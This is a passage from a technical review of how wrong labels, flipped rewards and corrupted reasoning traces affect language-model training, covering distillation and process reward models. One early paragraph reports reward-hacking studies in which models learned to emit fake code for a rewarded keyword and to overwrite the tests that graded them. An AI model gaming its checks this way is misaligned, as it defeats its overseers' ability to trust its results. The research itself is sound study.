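Models cope much better when the program flips rewards at random. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of solutions. Average scores stayed within about 1 point of the clean result at flip rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, then dropped sharply at 40%. Reversing every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage, so at a flip rate of p the average advantage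 is

(1 − 2p) × A

Random flips weaken the signal from ordinary labels by this same factor. The uncertainty in these scores is larger than 1 point, so 20% isn't an established safe limit.

Reversing the rewards of individual solutions did more harm than reversing those of whole groups at the same 10% rate, although most of these comparisons are based on only one or two runs. When all eight solutions in a group fail, reversing every reward leaves the rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from the group, but reversing just one gives that failed solution an advantage of +2.65.

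The worst outcomes come from errors that the model can learn to trigger. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal sums and rewarded any response containing the word "python", right or wrong. The models learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, reports that accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with correct rewards. Rewarding the word "Certainly" was less harmful, because a model can put it in front of a correct solution, but accuracy still reached only 64.3%.

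Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of reward errors matters more than their rate. They also describe an experiment that limits how far the recovery in Misra and colleagues' study can generalise. In that experiment, a program could overwrite the tests that graded it, and 1.2% of the fine-tuning traces showed a model cheating. During reinforcement learning, two of six models soon began to cheat and their real performance collapsed. Reinforcement learning removes habits learned from the traces if they lower the reward, but it can strengthen habits that raise it.

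A faulty dataset could cause both problems at once. If a developer fine-tunes a model on wrong answers and then uses the same answers as the answer key, the first stage makes the model more likely to produce the answers that the second stage wrongly rewards. This could make inactive labels active, though Misra and colleagues didn't test it.

### Random digits and shuffled steps in long traces

A much larger model, trained without any reinforcement learning, seemed barely affected by wrong steps. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 4,618 long traces that another model had written for hard mathematics problems. The traces contain attempted approaches, expressions of doubt, backtracking and checks of earlier work, and all of them reach the correct answer. Fine-tuning raised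 average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 54.2% to 66.3%.

The team then replaced digits in the traces with random ones. Accuracy was 64.5% with 20% of the digits replaced, 64.2% with 50%, 62.0% with 70%, and 2.7% with all of them replaced.

The sudden collapse occurs where the theory of random label errors predicts. The replacements come from all ten digits, so one in ten restores the original. At 70% replacement, the right digit still appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit 7%. At 100%, all ten digits are equally common, so the traces contain no information about which is correct. "100% corruption" therefore means a flip rate of 90%, the theoretical limit for digits.

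Li and colleagues emphasise how little accuracy fell at 70%, by 4.3 points. But the model was already good at mathematics, and clean training added only 12.1 points. Random digits therefore wiped out about 35% of what the model could have gained. The loss was uneven. On MATH-500, accuracy was 84.8% before training, 89.2% after clean training and 85.6% with 70% of the digits replaced, so little remained of the improvement. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, about two thirds of it remained. (Small differences in the averages mean little. One of the four benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so a single one moves the average by 0.8 points.)

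Changing the order of the reasoning did more harm. The team split each trace into steps, then shuffled some, deleted some, or replaced some with steps from other problems.

| Change | 33% of steps | 67% of steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Replaced with steps from other problems | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

Shuffling all the steps removed all but about 2 points of the gain from training. The model still wrote long responses full of phrases such as "Wait", but more than 92% of the responses began with such a phrase, before there was anything to reconsider. Replacing every step with one from another problem made the model much worse than it was before training.

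Training on correct text could also lower accuracy. Deleting all the steps, which left only a worked solution at the end of each example, lowered it by 4.7 points. In another comparison, Li and colleagues trained the model on short human-style solutions, and the average fell to about 44%. Long traces with 70% of their digits scrambled were thus far better training data than short solutions without inserted errors. Learning to explore and check apparently helped this model more than accurate numbers did.

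Shuffling a third of the steps reduced performance about as much as randomising 70% of the digits. This result supports a weaker claim than the one in the original subtitle of Li and colleagues' paper, that structure, not content, is what matters. In the published version, they write more cautiously that training on incorrect content still leads to significant gains.

### Explanations written to be false

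For *Unveiling Imitation Learning* (2024), Cho created false examples that, unlike random digits, support a particular wrong answer. The dataset has about 20,000 questions on science, common sense, reasoning and programming. For most of them, ChatGPT wrote one explanation for the correct answer and another for a wrong answer chosen at random from the remaining options. Cho could then set the exact share of false examples in each training mixture, and fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter models from two generations of LLaMA on each one.

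The newer model, LLaMA 2, averaged 57.00% accuracy over 16 benchmarks with no false examples, 55.80% with a quarter false, 54.11% with half, 51.08% with three quarters and 45.70% with all false. The size of the drop varied widely between benchmarks. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects with four options per question, it fell from 57.49% to 49.28% with three quarters false and to 19.74% with all false.

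If three quarters of the labels for a four-option question are false and spread evenly over the wrong options, all four options are equally common as labels. With that share of false labels, LLaMA 2 still scored far above the 25% that guessing would give on MMLU, so it was probably relying on what it knew before fine-tuning. When every label is false, a model can learn the simple rule of choosing anything except the right answer, but it has to recognise the right answer to avoid it. When asked which planet humans live on, the model fine-tuned only on false labels chose the Sun and gave a reason.

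The model was doing what all its examples had trained it to do, though Cho describes this as learning to lie intentionally. The false reasoning may also have contributed little to its answers. In the sample responses that Cho prints, the model gives its answer before explaining it, so the explanation can't have led it to the answer. The experiment measures only the combined effect of wrong answers and their matching explanations.

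Cho then retrained the fully corrupted LLaMA 2 on clean examples. The model recovered much of its accuracy on most benchmarks but didn't match one trained only on clean data. Cho calls full restoration "verging on irreversible" in the published abstract, but the results better fit the paper's conclusion, where Cho mentions a minor lasting loss.

Misra and colleagues saw almost complete recovery when they used reinforcement learning instead of retraining on clean examples. Retraining makes the model imitate correct text, while reinforcement learning tests the model's own solutions and directly lowers the probability of the wrong ones. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't establish that reinforcement learning is the better remedy.

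### Why 1 billion and 32 billion parameters gave such different results

The small model lost most of its accuracy when every trace contained one mistake, while the large one kept most of its accuracy when 70% of the digits were random. Size may not explain this difference, because almost everything else differed as well.

The larger model could solve most of the test problems before fine-tuning, so it mainly had to learn a longer and more careful way of working from the traces. OLMo-2-1B started at about 22% accuracy and had to learn some of the reasoning from the traces, including the wrong parts.

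Long traces also give a model more chances to get around an error. A GSM8K solution usually contains a few equations, and one mistake is enough to change the answer. After training on long traces, the 32-billion-parameter model wrote about 4,000 tokens per problem on MATH-500 and almost 16,000 on AIME. It often returned to the same quantity, so if one mention is wrong, others may be right. The errors Li and colleagues inserted were also local, whereas each mistake in the GSM8K traces carried through to the end.

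In the experiments with shuffled, deleted and replaced steps, the large model had another advantage, because it always saw a correct derivation after the damaged reasoning. Each example ended with a separate block containing the final solution and a step-by-step explanation, which Li and colleagues left untouched. They don't say that they also left it untouched when they randomised the digits. The fall to 2.7% suggests that they didn't, since correct numbers in that block would still have given the model correct answers to imitate.

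The kind of error probably matters most. When 70% of the digits are randomised, the correct digit is still the most common, but many of the GSM8K errors, like the omitted carries discussed earlier, follow a rule. If most traces divide where they should multiply, a model that has learned them well will divide too. In two of the three pairings of trace and answer, every contaminated example also trained the small model on a wrong final answer. Because pass@2 relies on sampled attempts, even a mistake less common than the right step will appear in some of them.

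A better model isn't necessarily more resistant to errors that follow a rule, because the knowledge that helps it ignore random mistakes can also help it learn consistent ones. LLaMA 2 was more accurate than LLaMA 1 after clean training, but it lost 11.3 points on average when all the training examples were false, compared with 6.8 for LLaMA 1. On MMLU, LLaMA 1 fell to about chance and LLaMA 2 fell below it.

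## Language models fine-tuned on wrong traces that models wrote themselves

Researchers know the location of every error they insert, but most wrong steps in today's training data come from the models that write the traces. In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) writes solutions and a developer trains a weaker model (the student) to imitate them. Developers usually keep only the solutions with correct final answers, which lets through some with wrong steps and discards many that are mostly right. Several teams have trained students on the discarded solutions.

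### Right answers with a wrong step

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics look for the first error in 3,400 solutions by twelve open models. Among the half that reached the right answer, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH (competition problems), and 32.2% and 51.8% on the olympiad sets OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. At least three experts had to agree on each verdict, and the team discarded about 30% of the solutions because they didn't, which could have raised or lowered these shares.

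*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) lists several ways a wrong step can lead to a right answer, including two errors that cancel each other, numerical coincidence, and intuition in place of strict elimination.

The share of right answers with a wrong step looks lower for recent frontier models. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected solutions to 79 hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 154 right answers, 24 (15.6%) came with a false step. But Yeadon and colleagues counted only false claims, whereas the *ProcessBench* annotators also counted missing justifications, so we can't conclude from the two figures that models have improved. The physics labels are also somewhat uncertain, because the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 after physicists and a pair of language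 models checked the solutions separately.

Audits that use a model as judge may overestimate how often right answers come with flawed reasoning. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used Qwen3-32B to check the reasoning behind right answers from three models and found flaws in 20% to 40% of cases. When they tested a range of judges, many flagged trivial faults such as an unsimplified fraction.

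In medicine, the measured error rate depended heavily on the judge. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) audited a teacher model from the DeepSeek-V3 family on medical exam questions. A model judge flagged 17.3% of its steps as wrong, and a clinician flagged 2.4%. If errors are independent, 74% of seven-step traces contain an error at the model judge's rate, compared with 16% at the clinician's. The clinician reviewed only 150 steps across three models, so the 2.4% is probably a single step from this teacher.

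### Students trained only on wrong answers

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared training on human-written solutions, model-written solutions with wrong answers, and model-written solutions with right answers. To produce the model-written solutions, Gemma-2-27B-IT, a model with 27 billion parameters, attempted each problem 64 times, and the team picked one attempt with a wrong answer and one with a right answer where both existed. The tests were MATH, GSM8K, short Python programs (MBPP), and Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four given numbers to hit a target. Each cell shows the best accuracy, in percent, after training on human solutions, wrong answers and right answers, in that order. Countdown has no human solutions.

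| Student | MATH | GSM8K | MBPP | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 17 / 19 / 23 | 29 / 40 / 38 | 22 / 26 / 29 | – / 16 / 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 / 23 / 22 | 39 / 59 / 58 | 40 / 43 / 49 | – / 21 / 38 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 / 53 / 52 | 70 / 69 / 70 | 28 / 45 / 47 | – / 18 / 34 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30 / 32 / 34 | | | |

Training on wrong answers worked better than training on human solutions in eight of the ten comparisons. The two exceptions are Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH and GSM8K, where the model was already strong and no training data helped much.

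The human solutions were a weak baseline, though. Without any fine-tuning, Gemma-2-2B scored 17% on MATH and Llama-3.1-8B scored 19% when given four worked examples in the prompt, the same scores as after training on human solutions. The table also shows each model's best scores. Chandra and colleagues also report averages, on which Llama-3.1-8B scored 17% on MATH with human solutions and 15% with wrong answers.

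The team repeated the training five times for Gemma-2-2B on MATH. The mean score was 16.2% with human solutions, 18.3% with model-written traces that had wrong answers, and 22.3% with those that had right answers. Training on the wrong traces therefore beat training on human solutions by about 2 points, but training on right answers from the same teacher scored another 4 points higher.

### Closeness to the student's own outputs

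Chandra and colleagues attribute the result partly to style. Before training, Gemma-2-2B had a loss of 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.58 on the wrong model-written ones, so it already assigned a higher probability to the model-written text. A model may learn more easily from text that resembles its own.

To test this, they had the 27-billion-parameter model rewrite the human MATH solutions in its own words without changing the reasoning. Accuracy rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B, higher than with any other training data. Correctness stayed the same, so the gain must have come from wording or layout. It is less clear that it came from the text being closer to what the model would write, because perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, fell by only 3%, from 3.996 to 3.873. In the printed example, the rewritten solution also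 ends with the answer line that the test prompt asks for, unlike the human original.

Another of their experiments shows that closeness isn't enough. They prompted the teacher to write completely flawed solutions with invented formulas. One solution multiplies by the square root of 24 to find the number of lemons needed for some lemonade. They then trained Gemma-2-2B on mixtures of these solutions and right-answer traces.

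| Share of completely flawed traces | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MATH (%) | 23 | 18 | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| Loss before training | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The loss before training hardly changes, so the flawed traces were about as close to the student's style as the good ones, yet accuracy fell by almost two thirds. The untrained model scored 12% without examples in its prompt, so making 25% of the traces flawed removed nearly half of the gain from training. Chandra and colleagues describe this result as tolerance of moderate error, because it still matches the result with human solutions.

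A student model's own solutions should be closer to its style than any teacher's. Gemma-2-2B scored 15% on MATH after training on its own wrong answers and 17% after training on human solutions. It scored 19% after training on its own right answers, although there were only 1,295 of them, compared with 7,044 wrong ones.

Closeness also fails to predict which of two sets of traces with right answers is better to train on. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, had DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b solve the same 500,000 or so problems and kept only solutions with the right answer. Students' training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on the DeepSeek traces and around 0.6 on the gpt-oss traces, yet all four students did worse with the DeepSeek traces. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 29.5% on five benchmarks after training on the DeepSeek traces and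 50.5% after training on the gpt-oss traces. The DeepSeek traces often started a new idea without following it through, and the students learned to do the same. Average loss may be a poor measure of closeness, since many predictable words can pull it down.

### 48,000 solutions to 3,000 problems

A larger experiment found almost no difference between training on right answers and training on wrong ones. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems from Qwen3-4B. They trained separate student models on the 22,222 solutions with right answers and the 25,778 with wrong ones. The table shows the students' average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks when trained with the standard loss.

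| Student | Before training | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

Across these students and a second type of loss, training on the wrong set kept an average of 97.7% of the accuracy and 94.7% of the gain over the untrained model. The gain is more informative, because accuracy includes what the student could already do. Llama did worse than average, keeping only 79% of its gain under the standard loss. Results were similar when the team used Gemma3-12B-it as the teacher, or science questions instead of mathematics.

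Yu and colleagues also tested students on the problems they had trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base answered 13.1% correctly before training, 34.6% after training on wrong answers, and 36.4% after training on right ones. A model that had memorised the wrong answers would have got every problem wrong, so the student was clearly not copying final answers. Yu and colleagues conclude that distillation mainly teaches a model to organise knowledge it already has into long, structured solutions, much as Misra and colleagues argued about the form of a trace.

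They also found that adding wrong traces can help when right ones are scarce. With 512 right traces, accuracy was 20.4%, and adding five wrong traces for each right one raised it to 26.4%. This also made the dataset six times as large, so a fair comparison would add more right traces instead. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports that wrong mathematics traces also improve results outside mathematics.

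### How wrong is a wrong answer?

Chandra and colleagues show two attempts at the same counting problem. A student must choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of the two mathematics courses, and the right answer is 9. One attempt splits the problem into nonsensical cases, counts some selections more than once, and gets 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. The other uses the correct cases but counts the ways to pick two courses from three as 6 instead of 3, and gets 15. A filter based on final answers keeps the first attempt and discards the second, even though the second is a better example of how to count.

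Such cases weren't rare in one very small sample. The team read ten right-answer and ten wrong-answer traces from each of two teachers. Six of the 20 right-answer traces had wrong reasoning, and 13 of the 20 wrong-answer traces had only minor problems.

The two sets may therefore differ much less in their steps than in their answers. Suppose every trace has 20 steps, each wrong-answer trace contains one fresh error, and 30% of right-answer traces also contain one. The flip rate is then 5% in the "all wrong" set and 1.5% in the "all right" set. The steps after an error may still be worth imitating, as in Misra and colleagues' corrupted traces. Yu and colleagues used a competent teacher, and many of its wrong traces were nearly correct. They accept that this limits their conclusion, which they say applies more to localised mistakes than to a collapse of the reasoning.

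Countdown may be the exception in Chandra and colleagues' results because a nearly correct attempt is less useful there. The task is to keep searching until the numbers reach the target, and every wrong trace stops before reaching it.

### Harder problems in the wrong set

A teacher makes more mistakes on hard problems, so sorting its traces by whether the final answer is correct also sorts them by difficulty. *OpenCodeReasoning* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 151,251 programs that passed their tests and, separately, on the same number that failed. The model scored 47.0% on the LiveCodeBench benchmark after training on the passing programs and 52.3% after training on the failing ones. The failing programs came from harder problems, which is a more plausible reason for their advantage than the bugs.

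The GSM8K comparison in *Shape of Thought* has the same flaw. It compares 594 wrong-answer traces, all the team collected, with 594 drawn at random from 6,913 right-answer traces. Problems that a strong model gets wrong are likely to be harder than average. Some may also have a faulty reference answer, so that a trace marked wrong is actually right. Zhu and Kang found such cases in reinforcement learning data.

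| Comparison | Same problems? | Same number of traces? | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues, MATH, Gemma-2-2B | At least 72% | Nearly | 22.3 | 18.3 |
| Chandra and colleagues, Countdown, Gemma-2-2B | Apparently | Yes | 36 | 16 |
| Chandra and colleagues, MBPP, Gemma-2-2B | 250 of 354 | Yes | 29 | 26 |
| Chandra and colleagues, GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | No | Yes | 38 | 40 |
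| Yu and colleagues, mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Base | Same pool, unequal shares | No, 16% more wrong | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| *OpenCodeReasoning*, LiveCodeBench | No | Yes | 47.0 | 52.3 |

Fine-tuning on traces with right answers gives better results than fine-tuning on traces with wrong answers when the problems in the two sets overlap most, but wrong-answer traces do as well or better when the overlap is smaller. In Yu and colleagues' data, a problem that the teacher solved 15 times out of 16 contributes 15 traces to the right set and one to the wrong set, so hard problems make up a larger share of the wrong set.

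Difficulty probably explains less of Yu and colleagues' result than of the programming result. In their other experiments, the choice of problems hardly mattered. Students learned as much from 500 problems with 128 attempts each as from 16,000 problems with four attempts each. Larger students also gained nearly as much from a few hundred problems they could already solve as from a random 3,000. All of these runs used only right answers, so they don't rule out an effect of difficulty in the wrong set.

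How much wrong traces harm a student model may depend on what it already knows. *Co-PatcheR* (2025), which describes a system that repairs faulty software, discards wrong answers because it found that they harmed the model. The paper suggests that pretraining includes plenty of ordinary mathematics but little software patching, so a small model has to learn both the content and the form of patching from the traces.

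### Wrong evidence, right answer

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) avoided the difficulty problem by pairing the same questions with either right or wrong traces. A program wrote the traces, so the study tests constructed errors, but it is better controlled than the studies above. Each right trace names the type of question and quotes the fact from the passage that answers it. The wrong version names the wrong type and quotes an irrelevant fact. The final answer is right in both versions.

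| Dataset and student | No trace | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp (overlapping events), Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO (web search questions), Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI (simple stories), Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
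| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Correct traces beat wrong ones in four of the seven comparisons. Wrong traces won the other three, but with Qwen3-1.7B on bAbI the difference was only three questions out of 376. Wrong traces won most clearly on CoTemp with the two small students, but correct traces won there with the larger Llama. In five of the seven comparisons, correct traces did worse than no trace, so these questions mostly didn't need one; the student can find the answer in the passage whatever the trace contains.

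Bhambri and colleagues also conclude that trace accuracy and answer accuracy are independent, because a statistical test found no significant link. But they report the test only for models trained on wrong traces, and failing to find a link doesn't prove that there is none. The trace scores on MARCO are also puzzling, because students trained to quote irrelevant facts quoted the right fact more often than students trained to quote it. This casts doubt on either the labels or the scoring.

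### What a fair comparison needs

None of these studies meets all the conditions for a fair test of model-written errors. Such a test would use one right and one wrong solution to each problem, matched in length and written by the same teacher. Researchers would check the steps in both solutions to measure the flip rate, and confirm that the wrong answers are wrong. They would train the students several times on a task that pretraining hasn't already covered, then test them on problems longer than those they trained on, because damaged iGSM traces did most of their harm on such problems.

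Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on final answers. Its accuracy rose, but about 30% of its right answers still had flawed reasoning. When they penalised those solutions like wrong answers, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems improved more slowly at first but ended up higher. Learning from flawed solutions seems to help a weak model find answers but limit how much a stronger one improves.

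The scoring should cover steps as well as answers, because answers can improve while steps get worse. After Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the medical teacher's traces, its accuracy by majority vote over 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 84.4%. The share of its steps that the model judge flagged also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%, and the clinician saw the same trend. The teacher's steps were cleaner than the student's both before and after training, so copied mistakes can't be the main cause. More likely, the student learned to write like an expert without the knowledge to get each claim right. Even on questions that it answered correctly both times, the share of flagged steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. If this student's traces were used to train another model, a filter on final answers would keep all the flagged steps that led to correct answers.

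## Wrong labels on whether a step is correct

To look for wrong steps that a filter on final answers misses, developers can score each step with a process reward model (PRM). But a PRM learns from labels on whether each step is correct, and those labels can be wrong too.

### How a label on a step reaches a final answer

To build a PRM, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with a small network that outputs a score at the end of each step. If y_t is the label of step t (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and r_t is the score, between 0 and 1, training makes this loss small:

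L = −Σ [y_t log r_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − r_t)]

Developers can use the scores to pick the best of N solutions (best-of-N selection), to reward a model in reinforcement learning, or to guide a search. In a search, a program scores unfinished solutions and continues only the highest-scoring ones. The search in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, for example, keeps the top three after each step.

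Selection and search don't change the model that writes the solutions, so a bad grader can only choose badly among the solutions that model produces. If all the candidates are right, or all are wrong, the step labels don't affect whether the chosen answer is right. Wrong labels can do more harm in search than in selection, because one low score can end a good solution before it reaches an answer. In reinforcement learning, wrong labels can also change the model that writes the solutions.

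The first large set of step labels, PRM800K, came from people. Lightman and colleagues required every labeller to mark 30 test questions before the main phase, then mixed 10 to 20 more into each round and removed labellers whose quality dropped. Human labelling on this scale is expensive, and *Math-Shepherd* (2023) later offered a cheap substitute, Monte Carlo labelling.

### Monte Carlo labelling on one problem

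*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a wrong solution to a problem that asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution divides 10101 by 3 to get 3367, then divides 3367 by 7 to get 481. Its third step treats 481 as prime, which leads to the answer 3 + 481 = 484. But 481 is 13 × 37, so the right answer is 3 + 37 = 40.

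To label the third step, a developer gives a model (the completer) the question and the first three steps, and has it finish the solution eight times. Under the usual rule, the step counts as correct if at least one of the eight attempts reaches 40. Suppose the completer relies on the false claim in seven attempts, but in the other it tests 481, finds the factor 13 and reaches 40. The wrong step then gets the label "correct". A PRM that Xie and colleagues trained on such labels gave the step a score of 88.9 out of 100.

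A correct step can also be mislabeled. In another problem, on subtraction in base 3, one step correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to decimal 23. If the completer makes a later mistake in all eight attempts, perhaps when converting the result back to base 3, this step gets the label "wrong". The same PRM gave it only 40.3 points.

If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

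1 − (1 − r)^K

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | "Correct" label with 4 attempts | With 8 attempts | With 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.5% | 33.7% | 56.0% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| 30% | 76.0% | 94.2% | 99.7% |

The formula doesn't depend on whether the step is correct. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, then with eight attempts a wrong step is labeled correct 57% of the time and a right step is labeled wrong 43% of the time. More attempts make right steps on hard problems less likely to be labeled wrong, but they also give the completer more chances to reach the right answer from a wrong step.

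*Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* attributes errors in such labels to the limited number of attempts. More attempts give a better estimate of r, but r measures how likely this completer is to succeed from this step, not whether the step is correct.

Developers could require more than one successful completion before labeling a step correct. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tried a range of thresholds and found that their PRMs got worse as the threshold rose. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, found the same on problems with images. A strict threshold rejects more wrong steps from which the completer recovers by luck, but it also rejects right steps on problems that are hard for the completer.

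A more capable completer doesn't automatically give better labels, because its ability affects which mistakes it makes. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared Monte Carlo labels with the expert labels in ProcessBench. Labels that placed the first error too early came mostly from questions the completer rarely solved. With a capable Qwen model, labels that placed it too late came mostly from questions the model usually solved, since it could recover from mistakes in the solutions it was given.

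### How often the labels are wrong

Human labels are the usual standard of comparison, but experts often disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts and added up to two more if the three disagreed. Among the flawed solutions they kept, the first three experts had agreed on 66.7% of those for grade-school problems and only 47.8% of those for the hardest olympiad set. Agreement was higher for error-free solutions, at 95.9% and 80.1% respectively.

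*LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for logic and science, discarded about 15% of its solutions, half the share that Zheng and colleagues discarded. But it required only two of three annotators to agree, so the lower figure doesn't mean its labels are more reliable.

Reported accuracies for Monte Carlo labels range widely. *Math-Shepherd* measured 86% on grade-school problems with four attempts per step. On harder problems from the PRM800K test set, Xie and colleagues found that the labels matched human ones 61.0% to 66.5% of the time, depending on which of seven Qwen models finished the solutions. Labels from the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, matched 63.1% of the time, less often than those from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion. For software tests, human checkers corrected 46 of 450 labels (10.2%). They reviewed existing labels instead of writing their own, which may have made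 them more lenient.

Accuracy can also look high because most steps are correct. In the image dataset that Li and colleagues used, only 3.6% of the steps are labelled "wrong". If all the dataset's labels were right, a labeller that marked every step as correct would be 96.4% accurate and catch no errors.

Language models can also judge steps directly. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a 32-billion-parameter model to label the steps of a system that answers questions by searching documents. In a human audit of 50 of the system's runs, the labels agreed with the human judgments 84% of the time. A stronger model judging the same kind of data was slightly stricter, giving about 7% fewer good marks.

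Even a proof checker can lead to wrong labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes translating each step into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and labelling it by whether Lean accepts the translation. One step correctly uses the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m, but it is labelled "wrong" because the translation names the library theorem in a form that the installed version doesn't accept. Whether a label is right also depends on the standard of correctness. *LeanPRM* marks any unjustified step as wrong, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution.

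### What flipped labels do to the scores

Consider a group of steps that look alike to the grader, of which a share q is truly correct. If each label flips with probability η, the share labelled correct becomes

q(1 − η) + (1 − q)η = q + η(1 − 2q)

The loss is lowest when the score equals this share, so a flexible grader with enough data learns it. At η = 20%, the score for a group with q = 0.9 falls to 0.74, and the score for a group with q = 0.1 rises to 0.26. (A simple logistic grader, whose score is a fixed S-shaped function of a weighted sum, can only approximate this, because the noisy shares never go below 0.2 or above 0.8.)

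Flips also make training more erratic. Each label moves the grader's parameters in proportion to r − y, the difference between score and label. Suppose the score is already at its true value, q. With clean labels, the square of that difference averages q(1 − q). With flips it averages

(1 − 4η)q(1 − q) + η

When the true target q is 0.9 and the flip rate η is 20%, the expected squared difference between a label and q rises from 0.09 to 0.218. Of this, 0.026 comes from the flips shifting the average label from 0.9 to 0.74, which more data can't fix. The other 0.192 is random scatter, which averages out over many labels. Someone who knows the flip rate can correct the shift by computing (score − η)/(1 − 2η), but needs about six times as many labels to estimate q as precisely as with clean ones.

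A developer who only wants to sort steps into right and wrong may not need to correct anything. The noisy score minus 0.5 equals (1 − 2η)(q − 0.5), which has the same sign as q − 0.5 whenever η is below one half, so a cut-off at 0.5 sorts steps the same way as it would without the noise.

One-sided errors do move the cut-off. Suppose right steps always get the right label, but a share a of wrong steps pass as correct. The score becomes

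q + a(1 − q)

At a = 20%, every group with q above 0.375 now scores over 0.5. Once a exceeds one half, every group does, and the grader never reports an error. Monte Carlo labelling can push a that high. In the table above, a 10% chance of recovery and eight attempts cause 57% of wrong steps to be labelled "right". If instead 20% of right steps are labelled "wrong" and no wrong steps are labelled "right", a group needs q above 0.625 to score over 0.5.

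The effect of wrong labels also depends on how developers combine step scores. Many multiply them, which is sensible if each score is the chance that a step is correct given the steps before it. A 20-step solution with 0.99 at every step then gets 0.82 and ranks above a five-step solution with 0.9 at every step, which gets 0.59. After 20% symmetric flips, the step scores become 0.794 and 0.74, and the products become 0.01 and 0.22. The shorter solution now ranks higher despite being less likely to be correct, although every step in both solutions still scores above the 0.5 cut-off. Averaging the scores, or using the lowest one, would keep the original order.

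Rejecting a solution for any failed step has a similar bias against length. If the grader wrongly fails 5% of correct steps, independently of each other, it rejects

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

of all correct 20-step solutions. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it still rejects 18%.

### Better graders, similar answers

Zhang and colleagues compared the three sources of labels by training PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, which measures how accurately a PRM locates the first error in flawed solutions and how accurately it accepts correct ones. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of these two accuracies. They also used each PRM to choose one of eight solutions to each problem from seven mathematics and science benchmarks.

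| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers, best of 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, from *Math-Shepherd* | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Monte Carlo, their own | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human, from PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

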